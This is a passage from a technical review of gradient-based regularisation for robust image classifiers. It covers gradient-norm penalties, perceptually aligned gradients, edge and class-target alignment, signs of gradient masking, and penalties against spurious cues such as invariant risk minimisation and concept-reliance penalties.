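|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.00% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
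| ResNet-50, adversarial | 34.96% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 0.00% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 56.16% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L, ordinary | 0.00% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 59.56% | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

Adversarially trained networks have gradients 50 to 100 times smaller than normally trained ones. Within each network, the gradient is also smaller on images where the attack fails, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The averages are consistent only if the "succeeded" group includes images that the network misclassified before any attack, and for the adversarially trained Swin-B these make up more than half of the group. A misclassified image has a large loss gradient partly because the error p − y is large, so the sevenfold difference reflects errors on unattacked images as well as vulnerability to attack.

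The smallest gradient norm in the table, an average of 0.03, comes from the ordinary ResNet-50 on the 0.25% of photographs (about 25) where PGD failed. These images are not robust, since AutoAttack broke every one. Their gradients are probably small because the model is overconfident, as in the rescaling counterexample. There are too few of these images to have much effect on the average over all the photographs.

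Penalising the gradient may also make its size less informative about whether the network is wrong. In the adversarially trained Swin Transformer, nearly all misclassified photographs have large gradients, whereas in the most robust gradient-penalised one, many have small gradients. The penalty also shrinks gradients at misclassified images, where this does not improve robust accuracy.

### From training images to new ones

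In the experiment on enlarged images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also compared gradient norms on training and test images. After about 50 epochs, the norms on the training images kept falling and no longer depended on image size, even without regularisation. The norms on the test images rose and scaled with the square root of the number of pixels, as in an untrained network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradient properties away from the training data.

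A gradient penalty may lose its influence once the network fits the training images well, because the gradients on those images are then already small. The penalty's value on the training data is then almost useless for predicting gradients on new images, so researchers should measure gradients on held-out images. Stopping training early also helps. The networks were considerably less vulnerable, though slightly less accurate, at the epochs with the lowest test loss than at the end of training.

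These networks were trained with PGD at varying strengths, not with a gradient penalty, so they give only indirect evidence about penalties. On ImageNet, the penalty's effect did carry over to validation photographs, where the penalised Swin Transformer's gradients were as small as those of the adversarially trained one. The larger dataset and the heavy augmentation, which mixes, distorts and partly erases training images, may explain why the effect carried over here.

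### A difference that did not work as a penalty

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the penalised Swin Transformer with the more robust, adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network has a slightly larger mean gradient but more gradient entries very close to zero, and nearly all of the extra ones are in the green colour channel. They suspect a link to the special role of green in image coding, since cameras commonly use filters that treat green differently, but they could not test this without the raw sensor data.

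They tested whether the difference could be used in training by doubling the weight of the green channel in the gradient penalty. Robust accuracy fell from 51.66% to 51.38% and clean accuracy from 77.74% to 77.38%. Drops this small could be chance, but there was clearly no gain. The result shows that a visible difference between two models can easily fail as a training target, but it doesn't rule out that sparse green gradients matter. The heavier penalty may have shrunk gradients across the whole channel without making them sparser, and they do not report which happened.

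### Why robust networks have gradients that look like images

The direction of the gradient is a more promising candidate. Displayed as a picture, an ordinary network's input gradient looks like noise, while a robust network's gradient resembles the input photograph. Researchers call gradients that resemble the input perceptually aligned. They also use the term when changing an image along the gradient towards a class gradually adds features that people recognise as belonging to that class.

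Perceptually aligned gradients also appear with robustness methods other than adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them under randomised smoothing. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports them for another robustness loss, where following the gradient turns a handwritten 0 into a 5. But how aligned a model appears depends heavily on the measure. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the inputs that a model accepts as members of a class. By that measure, even the most robust models score only slightly above chance.

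Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the effect through the geometry of the data. Natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A small change along the surface gives another natural image, and a change at right angles to it adds something like static. Split the gradient of a class output into these two parts, g = g_on + g_off. For small Gaussian noise u of variance σ², the average squared change in the output is

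σ²·‖g‖₂² for the whole noise, and σ²·‖g_off‖₂² for its off-manifold part.

The ratio of the two, ‖g_off‖₂²/‖g‖₂², is also the off-manifold share of the squared gradient norm. Having a gradient that lies along the manifold is therefore the same property as being relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise.

This also explains how penalising the gradient's size can change its direction. The squared norm is the sum of an on-manifold and an off-manifold part, ‖g_on‖₂² + ‖g_off‖₂². The network needs some on-manifold slope to tell the classes apart, so shrinking that part raises the ordinary loss, while the off-manifold part can shrink with little effect on it. In CIFAR-10 networks trained with gradient penalties, smoothing or adversarial training, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, and sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Under still stronger regularisation, on-manifold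 sensitivity also fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment by comparing the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned in which direction an image becomes more typical. As regularisation got stronger, alignment rose and then fell, while the networks kept getting less sensitive to noise. Gradients can therefore keep shrinking while their alignment worsens, at least in networks too heavily regularised to be accurate. The tests used random noise rather than attacks, so they do not show what happens to robust accuracy once alignment starts to fall.

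### Aligning the gradient with edges

To find out whether direction can produce robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained for it. They first compared each network's saliency map, the largest absolute gradient of the class score at each pixel, with the edges in the photograph. An edge map is large wherever brightness changes sharply:

e(x) = (horizontal derivative)² + (vertical derivative)².

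On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin Transformer and +0.56 for both robust ones. They then left out the gradient-norm penalty and added

1 − cos(∇z_t, e(x)),

where z_t is the score of one class t, drawn at random in favour of classes that the network finds likely. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chances of being drawn are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Like GradAlign's cosine, this penalty sets a direction and no size.

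| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Edge correlation, saliency map | Edge correlation, loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 | +0.39 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% | +0.56 | +0.57 |

Edge alignment, a simple target, reached 62% of adversarial training's robust accuracy without attacked images or any term for gradient size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity "directly causes robustness".

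Their failed attempts make that reading harder to accept. When they aligned the saliency map with the edges, training succeeded but the network was not robust. The saliency map shows only the gradient's magnitude, and the network had learned gradients that were large at the edges but flipped between positive and negative from pixel to pixel. Large gradients at the edges, which are all that a saliency map's edge correlation measures, are therefore not enough to make a network robust. A third version, which aligned the loss gradient with the edges, made no progress in 27 epochs.

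A network can also satisfy the successful version without changing any prediction. Adding the same function h(x) to every class score adds the same gradient, ∇h, to each score's gradient but affects neither the loss nor the predicted class. If ∇h is large and points along e(x) at the training images, the edge penalty almost vanishes and the network is as vulnerable as before. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that the gradients of ordinary classifiers can change arbitrarily without affecting loss or accuracy.

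The network didn't rely on this trick alone, or it would have scored close to 0% under AutoAttack. The loss gradient's edge correlation also rose, from −0.44 to +0.39, and the slope shared by all the classes can't explain that rise because it cancels out of the loss gradient. But the shared slope may still account for part of the alignment. The edge-trained network has the highest saliency-map correlation in the table, while its loss-gradient correlation is clearly lower than those of the other robust networks, as would be expected if it did.

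### A separate target for each class

*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) adds a penalty of 1 − cos(∇z_t, target) for every training image x and class t. Each class has a different target, so a shared slope cannot fully satisfy the penalty. In the simplest versions, the target is r_t − x, which points from the image towards a representative r_t of class t. This representative is an arbitrary training image from the class, the class mean, or the nearest of a limited set of images in the class. In a more elaborate version, a diffusion model supplies the direction that would make the image more typical of the class.

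The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned, one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned, class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned, nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
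| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

Ganz and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty improved both robustness and alignment, with alignment judged by eye. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, training for alignment with the diffusion model beat adversarial training by almost 20 points under ℓ2 attacks. Adding the penalty to two forms of adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.9 and 2.2 points against the attacks used in training, and by 3.9 and 5.3 points against attacks in the other norm. The method may help less on larger problems, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe its benefits on TinyImageNet as small.

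It's odd that one arbitrary image per class works about as well as the class mean. A direction towards a random photograph of a horse has little to do with how people see horses. A look at what these targets imply suggests another explanation. The score

z_t = −½·‖x − r_t‖₂²

has exactly the gradient r_t − x, so it meets the target perfectly everywhere. The difference between two such scores is

z_s − z_t = x·(r_s − r_t) + a constant,

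which is linear in x. The targets therefore pull the network towards a classifier that picks the nearest representative, with straight boundaries and no curvature in the score differences. The trained networks can't have followed this pull all the way, because such a crude rule would not get close to 79% clean accuracy. But specifying directions at many images at once constrains the whole shape of the classifier, and that may matter more than whether the gradients look meaningful.

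### Aligning the gradient with the image itself

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) uses gradient-feature alignment, which aligns the loss gradient g with the input x and, in one version, does the same for the features in the next layers. Its guarantee is that if g points exactly along x, then g·δ = 0 for every perturbation δ at right angles to x, so such a perturbation does not change the loss to first order.

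An attacker has no reason to use only perturbations at right angles to x. A step of length ε along the gradient g still raises the loss by ε·‖g‖₂ to first order, as it would for any other gradient of that length. Lin and colleagues reply that perturbations parallel to the image only strengthen or weaken its existing features. This is a plausible assumption about the network, but it is not part of the proof.

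The alignment also generalises poorly to new images. The cosine at the input was about 0.94 on training images but 0.47 to 0.54 on test images. At the test values, the component of the gradient at right angles to the image has 84% to 88% of the gradient's length, and the guarantee is about exactly those directions.

The CIFAR-10 attack results show several warning signs of gradient masking. Accuracy with three aligned layers was 74.6% under PGD but 57.3% under the gradient-free Square attack. It was 57.8% under APGD but only 19.4% under targeted APGD, compared with 28.0% for adversarial training, so the claim that the method outperforms adversarial training does not hold under the targeted attack. The results also list about 86% accuracy under AutoAttack for every network, including the undefended one, which APGD had reduced to 0.12%. AutoAttack includes a form of APGD, so those figures must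 come from a faulty set-up.

### Separating direction from size

None of these experiments separates the effect of the gradient's direction from the effect of its size. The gradient can still shrink under a cosine penalty, even though the penalty doesn't reward shrinking it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report no gradient norm for the edge-trained network, and Ganz and colleagues do not control for gradient size in their main experiments.

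Suppose a gradient has an on-manifold part of length 1 and an off-manifold part of length 10. Training can bring it to 45 degrees from the manifold in two ways. It can cut the off-manifold part to 1, which shrinks the whole gradient from about 10 to 1.4, or raise the on-manifold part to 10, which lengthens the gradient to 14. A cosine penalty has the same value in both cases. The ordinary loss probably favours the first, because the data limit how steep the classifier can usefully be along the manifold. Robustness would then come from the gradient's smaller size, and changing its direction would be the means of shrinking it.

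In the first-order theory, the estimated rise in loss under an ℓ2 attack depends only on the gradient's length. Changing the gradient's direction without shortening it therefore cannot explain how Ganz and colleagues got from 0% to 55%, unless curvature or the gaps between class scores also changed.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the gradient's direction has some influence, because the relevant norm is ‖g‖₁. At a fixed ℓ2 length, a gradient concentrated on fewer pixels, such as those along edges, has a smaller ℓ1 norm. If an evenly spread gradient is confined to a tenth of the pixel values, its ℓ1 norm falls by a factor of √10, or about 3. Concentration alone would produce the hundredfold difference between the ordinary and the adversarially trained Swin-B only if the gradient were confined to about 15 of the 150,528 values in a photograph.

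A proper control would compare two sets of networks, one trained with edge alignment and one without, that have the same distribution of distances to the decision boundary on test images, as estimated by FAB-T. Matching the raw gradient norm would not be enough, because rescaling the scores changes it. If the aligned networks are still more robust, and their loss is no less curved, the gradient's direction contributes to robustness independently of its size.

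Another useful control is to align a network with a meaningless target, such as the edges of a different photograph or equally sparse blurred noise. If a network aligned with the wrong photograph's edges also reached 35%, resemblance to the image would not be the cause.

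## Gradient penalties for other kinds of robustness: misleading cues, new environments and stable explanations

The direction of a gradient matters more obviously when the threat is a misleading cue in the training data rather than an attacker. If most training photographs of cows show green pasture and most of those of camels show sand, a network can succeed in training by recognising the landscape. It will then fail on a cow standing on a beach, as *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes. Swapping a pasture for a beach changes the image far more than any usual perturbation budget allows, so robust accuracy does not measure this failure.

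Worst-group accuracy reveals when a network relies on a misleading cue. An evaluator sorts the test images by class and cue, computes the accuracy for each group, and reports the lowest. For example, images of cows and camels, each on grass or sand, form four groups. If 5% of the images show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, a network that labels every grass image "cow" and every sand image "camel" has an ordinary accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

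The other common score is accuracy in an unseen environment, meaning on data collected under conditions absent from the training data. For one such test, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green. The digit predicts the label correctly in 75% of images. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test environment. In training, a classifier that uses only colour is therefore more accurate than one that identifies every digit correctly, but in the test environment it scores 10% and the other scores 75%.

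### Marking the inputs that should not matter

If someone can point to the cue, a penalty can target the gradient there and leave the rest alone. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have an annotator mark the irrelevant inputs in each training example. Besides ordinary weight decay, they add to the loss

λ · the sum over marked inputs d of (∂/∂x_d of [the sum over classes k of log p_k])²,

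where p_k is the probability that the network gives class k. They considered rewarding large gradients on the relevant inputs instead, but those gradients should be small when an example lies far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

With two classes, let s be the difference between their scores and p the probability of the first. The gradient of the sum of log-probabilities is (1 − 2p)·∇s, whereas the gradient of the loss for an example of the first class is −(1 − p)·∇s. As p approaches 1, the loss gradient vanishes, but the gradient of the sum approaches −∇s. Greater confidence therefore does not make a penalty on the sum's gradient vanish. The penalty does vanish at p = 0.5, where the two classes are equally probable. Up to a constant factor, this penalty is the uniform-distribution variant that Ross and Doshi-Velez later tried as a defence.

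The main test was Decoy MNIST, in which each image has a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner. The square's shade indicates the digit in training but is random in the test. A small ReLU network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test. Penalising the gradient on the squares raised its test accuracy to about 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on ordinary MNIST.

This success is a little surprising, because a gradient describes only tiny changes and the squares' shades differ by up to 225 of the 255 levels. The training images probably helped, because they contain ten shades, 25 levels apart. If a network still used the shade, its output would have to be flat at each of the ten and steep in between. Such a network is possible, but learning the digits was evidently easier.

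Ross and colleagues ran a similar test on a dataset that combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements of breast tumours. Removing the iris columns from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. A network trained with a penalty on those columns had almost the same accuracy with and without them.

Choosing λ is harder here than for an adversarial defence. The validation data usually contain the same misleading cue as the training data, so a network that uses the cue scores higher on validation accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large. In their tests, a λ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one reduced accuracy to chance.

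The other difficulty is getting the annotations. On small artificial images that two different rules could classify, the network always learned the same rule without the penalty, and the penalty could make it learn the other. This took annotations on about 5% of the training examples, or only 50 examples if every training batch included some of them. Those annotations were easy to make because they marked fixed positions, such as the corners. A landscape background is harder to mark because the same pixel may show grass in one photograph and a cow in the next.

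### Penalising an internal concept

A network's internal activations may represent "water background" more simply than its pixels do. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work inside, move the penalty there. They split the network at some layer into an encoder, which turns an image into an activation vector z, and a readout s(z), such as the score of a class. They then find a direction v, of length 1, along which activations move when the concept changes, and penalise

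the average over the data of ν(z, v)²,

where ν measures how strongly the readout relies on the concept. They compare seven versions of ν, including these three:

- **Gradient:** ν = ∇s(z)·v, the slope of the readout along v.
- **Noise:** ν = s(z + ξv) − s(z), where ξ is a random number with mean zero and variance σ².
- **Deletion:** ν = s(z) − s(z − (z·v)v), the change in the readout when the concept's component is removed.

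For a linear readout, s(z) = w·z + b, they prove that the choice of measure does not change the best solution if at least one readout with the lowest possible ordinary loss also has w·v = 0. The three measures equal w·v, ξ(w·v) and (z·v)(w·v). Squaring and averaging them gives c·(w·v)², where c is 1, σ² and the average of (z·v)² respectively. All three penalties are therefore zero exactly when w·v = 0. A readout that meets the condition minimises both the ordinary loss and the penalty, so the lowest total equals the lowest ordinary loss. Any other readout that reaches this total must also have the lowest ordinary loss and a zero penalty. This holds for every λ above zero, and c affects only the speed of training.

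The proof does not cover cases where ignoring the concept raises the ordinary loss. The two terms then conflict, and different values of c lead to different compromises at the same λ. The proof also does not cover cross-entropy on perfectly separable data, because the loss then has no minimiser.

With a ReLU readout, the versions measure different things. The gradient version depends only on which units are on at z, while noise and deletion can switch units on or off. Take a readout that depends only on the concept's component t = z·v,

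s = max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. The table gives each penalty at two values of t, with σ = 1.

| Concept component | Gradient | Noise | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| t = 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

At t = 2, the whole score comes from the concept, but the gradient penalty is zero. The flat-then-steep counterexample therefore also applies inside the network. The difference may be small in practice, since all seven versions brought worst-group accuracy above 94% with a three-layer GELU readout on a fixed encoder.

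Fel and colleagues tested the method on their own version of Waterbirds, a standard set of images that paste birds onto land or water scenes. In all 2,066 training images, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. The test set shows 256 other birds on both backgrounds. The researchers fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, and recomputed v every 100 steps. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% without a penalty and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties on the last layer, depending on the version of the penalty.

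Each of the four test groups has 128 images, so the best and worst versions differ by about six images, and their ranking means little. The gain of more than 40 points over ordinary training is too large to be chance. It relied on 64 extra birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The difference between the average activations on water and on land gave v, which required no bird labels.

Choosing v well mattered more than choosing ν. With a fixed encoder and one version of the penalty, using the difference of averages as v gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while using the direction found by a classifier trained to detect the background gave about 80%. The direction that best detects the background can be a worse one to penalise. Suppose that switching from land to water moves the activation by (1, 1), and that unrelated variation has a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in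 the second. The best linear detector weights the coordinates by (1, 100), because the second is much less noisy. A readout with weights (1, −0.01) has no slope along that direction, so its gradient penalty is zero, but its output still changes by 0.99 when the background switches.

Chest X-rays are a more realistic case. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the image, so a network can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. When every training patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for training on balanced data. Reliance penalties closed most of this gap, and some versions matched or exceeded balanced training when a language model picked out the suspicious features. Each test group had only 25 patients, so a single patient changes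 a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

Training against a concept can also change how the network encodes it, so researchers have to refit the measure to the trained network before trusting a low value.

### One predictor for every environment

Both methods need someone to identify the cue. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, needs only training data from several environments in which the cue's strength varies. It searches for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The link between landscape and animal varies from place to place, so the best classifier based on landscape varies too, but the best classifier based on the animal's shape should stay the same.

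Checking this exactly would require training a separate classifier for each environment at every step. Their practical version fixes the classifier to a single multiplier, w = 1, on the network's output f, and minimises

the sum over environments e of [ R_e(f) + λ·(dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. The derivative here is with respect to the multiplier, not the input, and it stands in for optimality in every environment. For a convex loss, a zero derivative means that no rescaling of the output would lower the loss in that environment.

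This condition is weaker than optimality. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) considers every small adjustment to the output that depends only on its current value. If none of them changes the loss to first order, convexity guarantees that the predictor is optimal among all functions of that output. The practical penalty covers only one such adjustment, multiplying every output by the same number.

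One of their own examples is small enough to solve by hand. A cause X₁ has variance σ². The target is Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², and an effect is X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. For the predictor f = a·X₁ + c·X₂ and the squared error, the derivative in the penalty is

2σ²·[(a + c)(a + c − 1) + c(c − 1)] + 2c².

It can be zero at both values of σ² only if the bracket and c are both zero, which leaves a = 0 or a = 1. With a = 0, the model always predicts zero and has a total error of 60 over the two environments. With a = 1, it is the causal rule f = X₁ and has a total error of 30. Training with the penalty therefore selects the causal rule, whereas ordinary training puts nearly all the weight on the effect, X₂, because f = X₂ has a total error of only 2.

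But no finite λ removes the effect completely. For small c, a network can adjust a so that the penalty grows only with the fourth power of c, while the ordinary error falls in proportion to c. Even at λ = 10,000, the total is lowest when c is about 0.12. A small penalty in the training environments therefore doesn't limit the error in a new one. Arjovsky and colleagues include among the possible environments one that sets X₂ to a million, where the prediction would be wrong by more than 100,000.

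"Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that, for linear representations, invariance in the training environments carries over to all environments if more than d − r + d/r training environments differ sufficiently, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. The simulations had 20 inputs, 10 of which were causes, so the guarantee would require more than 12 environments. With only three, IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary training in all eight set-ups, usually by orders of magnitude. The researchers could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks, and they left open whether some predictors that are not invariant might satisfy both terms of the objective.

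*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that such predictors exist. It separates the inputs' underlying features into invariant ones and environmental ones, whose link to the label varies. In the linear case, if there are no more training environments than environmental features, some representation depends on the environmental features and still meets IRM's condition exactly. In the nonlinear case, the proof constructs a predictor that acts like the ideal invariant one on inputs typical of the training environments and like an ordinarily trained one on all others. The share of atypical inputs in training is at most

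exp(−d_e·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8),

where d_e is the number of environmental features and ε > 1 sets how far from an environment's centre an input can lie and still count as typical. With d_e = 100 and ε = 2, the share is about four in a million. Only these inputs contribute to the penalty, so it is tiny. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, almost every input is atypical, and the predictor fails just as ordinary training does.

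Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who co-developed IRM, compared it with other methods on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). When they tuned every method with the same effort, none clearly outperformed well-tuned ordinary training. IRM also would not have helped with the Waterbirds images above, because a cue that agrees with the label in every training image does not vary between environments.

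### Stable explanations without a penalty

Many tools explain a prediction by displaying the input gradient as a picture of the pixels that mattered. If a tiny change to the photograph gives a very different picture, the explanation is of little use. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measure this by searching for the small perturbation that turns the gradient the furthest. Their score is

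2·sin(α/2),

where α is the angle between the explanations before and after. It runs from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal. The search also includes a small term that discourages perturbations that change the predicted probabilities.

How far the gradient can turn depends on the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues aim to reduce this curvature by raising the learning rate instead of adding a penalty. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature κ with respect to a parameter, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the parameter's displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηκ at each step. If κ is greater than 2/η, the parameter moves further away with each step, so training cannot settle there. A high learning rate therefore steers training towards minima with low curvature in the parameters. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that this leads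 to low curvature in the inputs too, because a layer multiplies its weights by its inputs.

Their proof of this link assumes that training is close to convergence, that the loss is smooth, and that a certain ratio of layer activations to weights and input slopes does not fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the last assumption only on a three-layer network for MNIST.

The main experiments train a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each run stops at a set training loss, so the networks fit the training data about equally well.

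| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| ReLU replaced after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

For the ResNet-50, the higher learning rate reduces the sensitivity from 0.61 (a turn of about 35 degrees) to 0.10 (about 6 degrees). The transformer starts at about 6 degrees and drops to 4. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the method in the third row explicit curvature regularisation, but its formula is Ross and Doshi-Velez's squared penalty on the loss gradient. It does as well as the high learning rate on the ResNet-50 and is slightly more accurate on both networks, but takes about four times as long to train.

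The comparison somewhat favours the high learning rate. The baseline rate was deliberately set low enough for every method to train without diverging, and the penalty and adversarial training used the same rate. The baseline's poor accuracy suggests that this rate was too low for ordinary training. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method would be fairer, and might also show whether a penalty gives any further benefit at the higher rate.

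The last row shows that the sensitivity score means little by itself. Swapping the ResNet-50's activation function after training made its explanations perfectly stable but its predictions no better than guessing. The score also doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct or whether the perturbation could change the prediction, so it can't stand in for robust accuracy. The perturbations were also so small that, spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 values, they would change each one by less than 0.3% of its standard deviation.

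A higher learning rate often makes explanations based on attention less stable. Attention weights determine how a transformer combines different parts of an image. The usual softmax forces these weights to add up to 1, and higher learning rates concentrate them on fewer parts of the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the more concentrated the weights can become, the further a perturbation can shift them. In their tests, higher learning rates improved stability again when they replaced the softmax with a function that does not normalise the weights, but this change rules out reusing the parameters of existing pretrained transformers. They have not yet tried the method on the full ImageNet or on pretrained networks.
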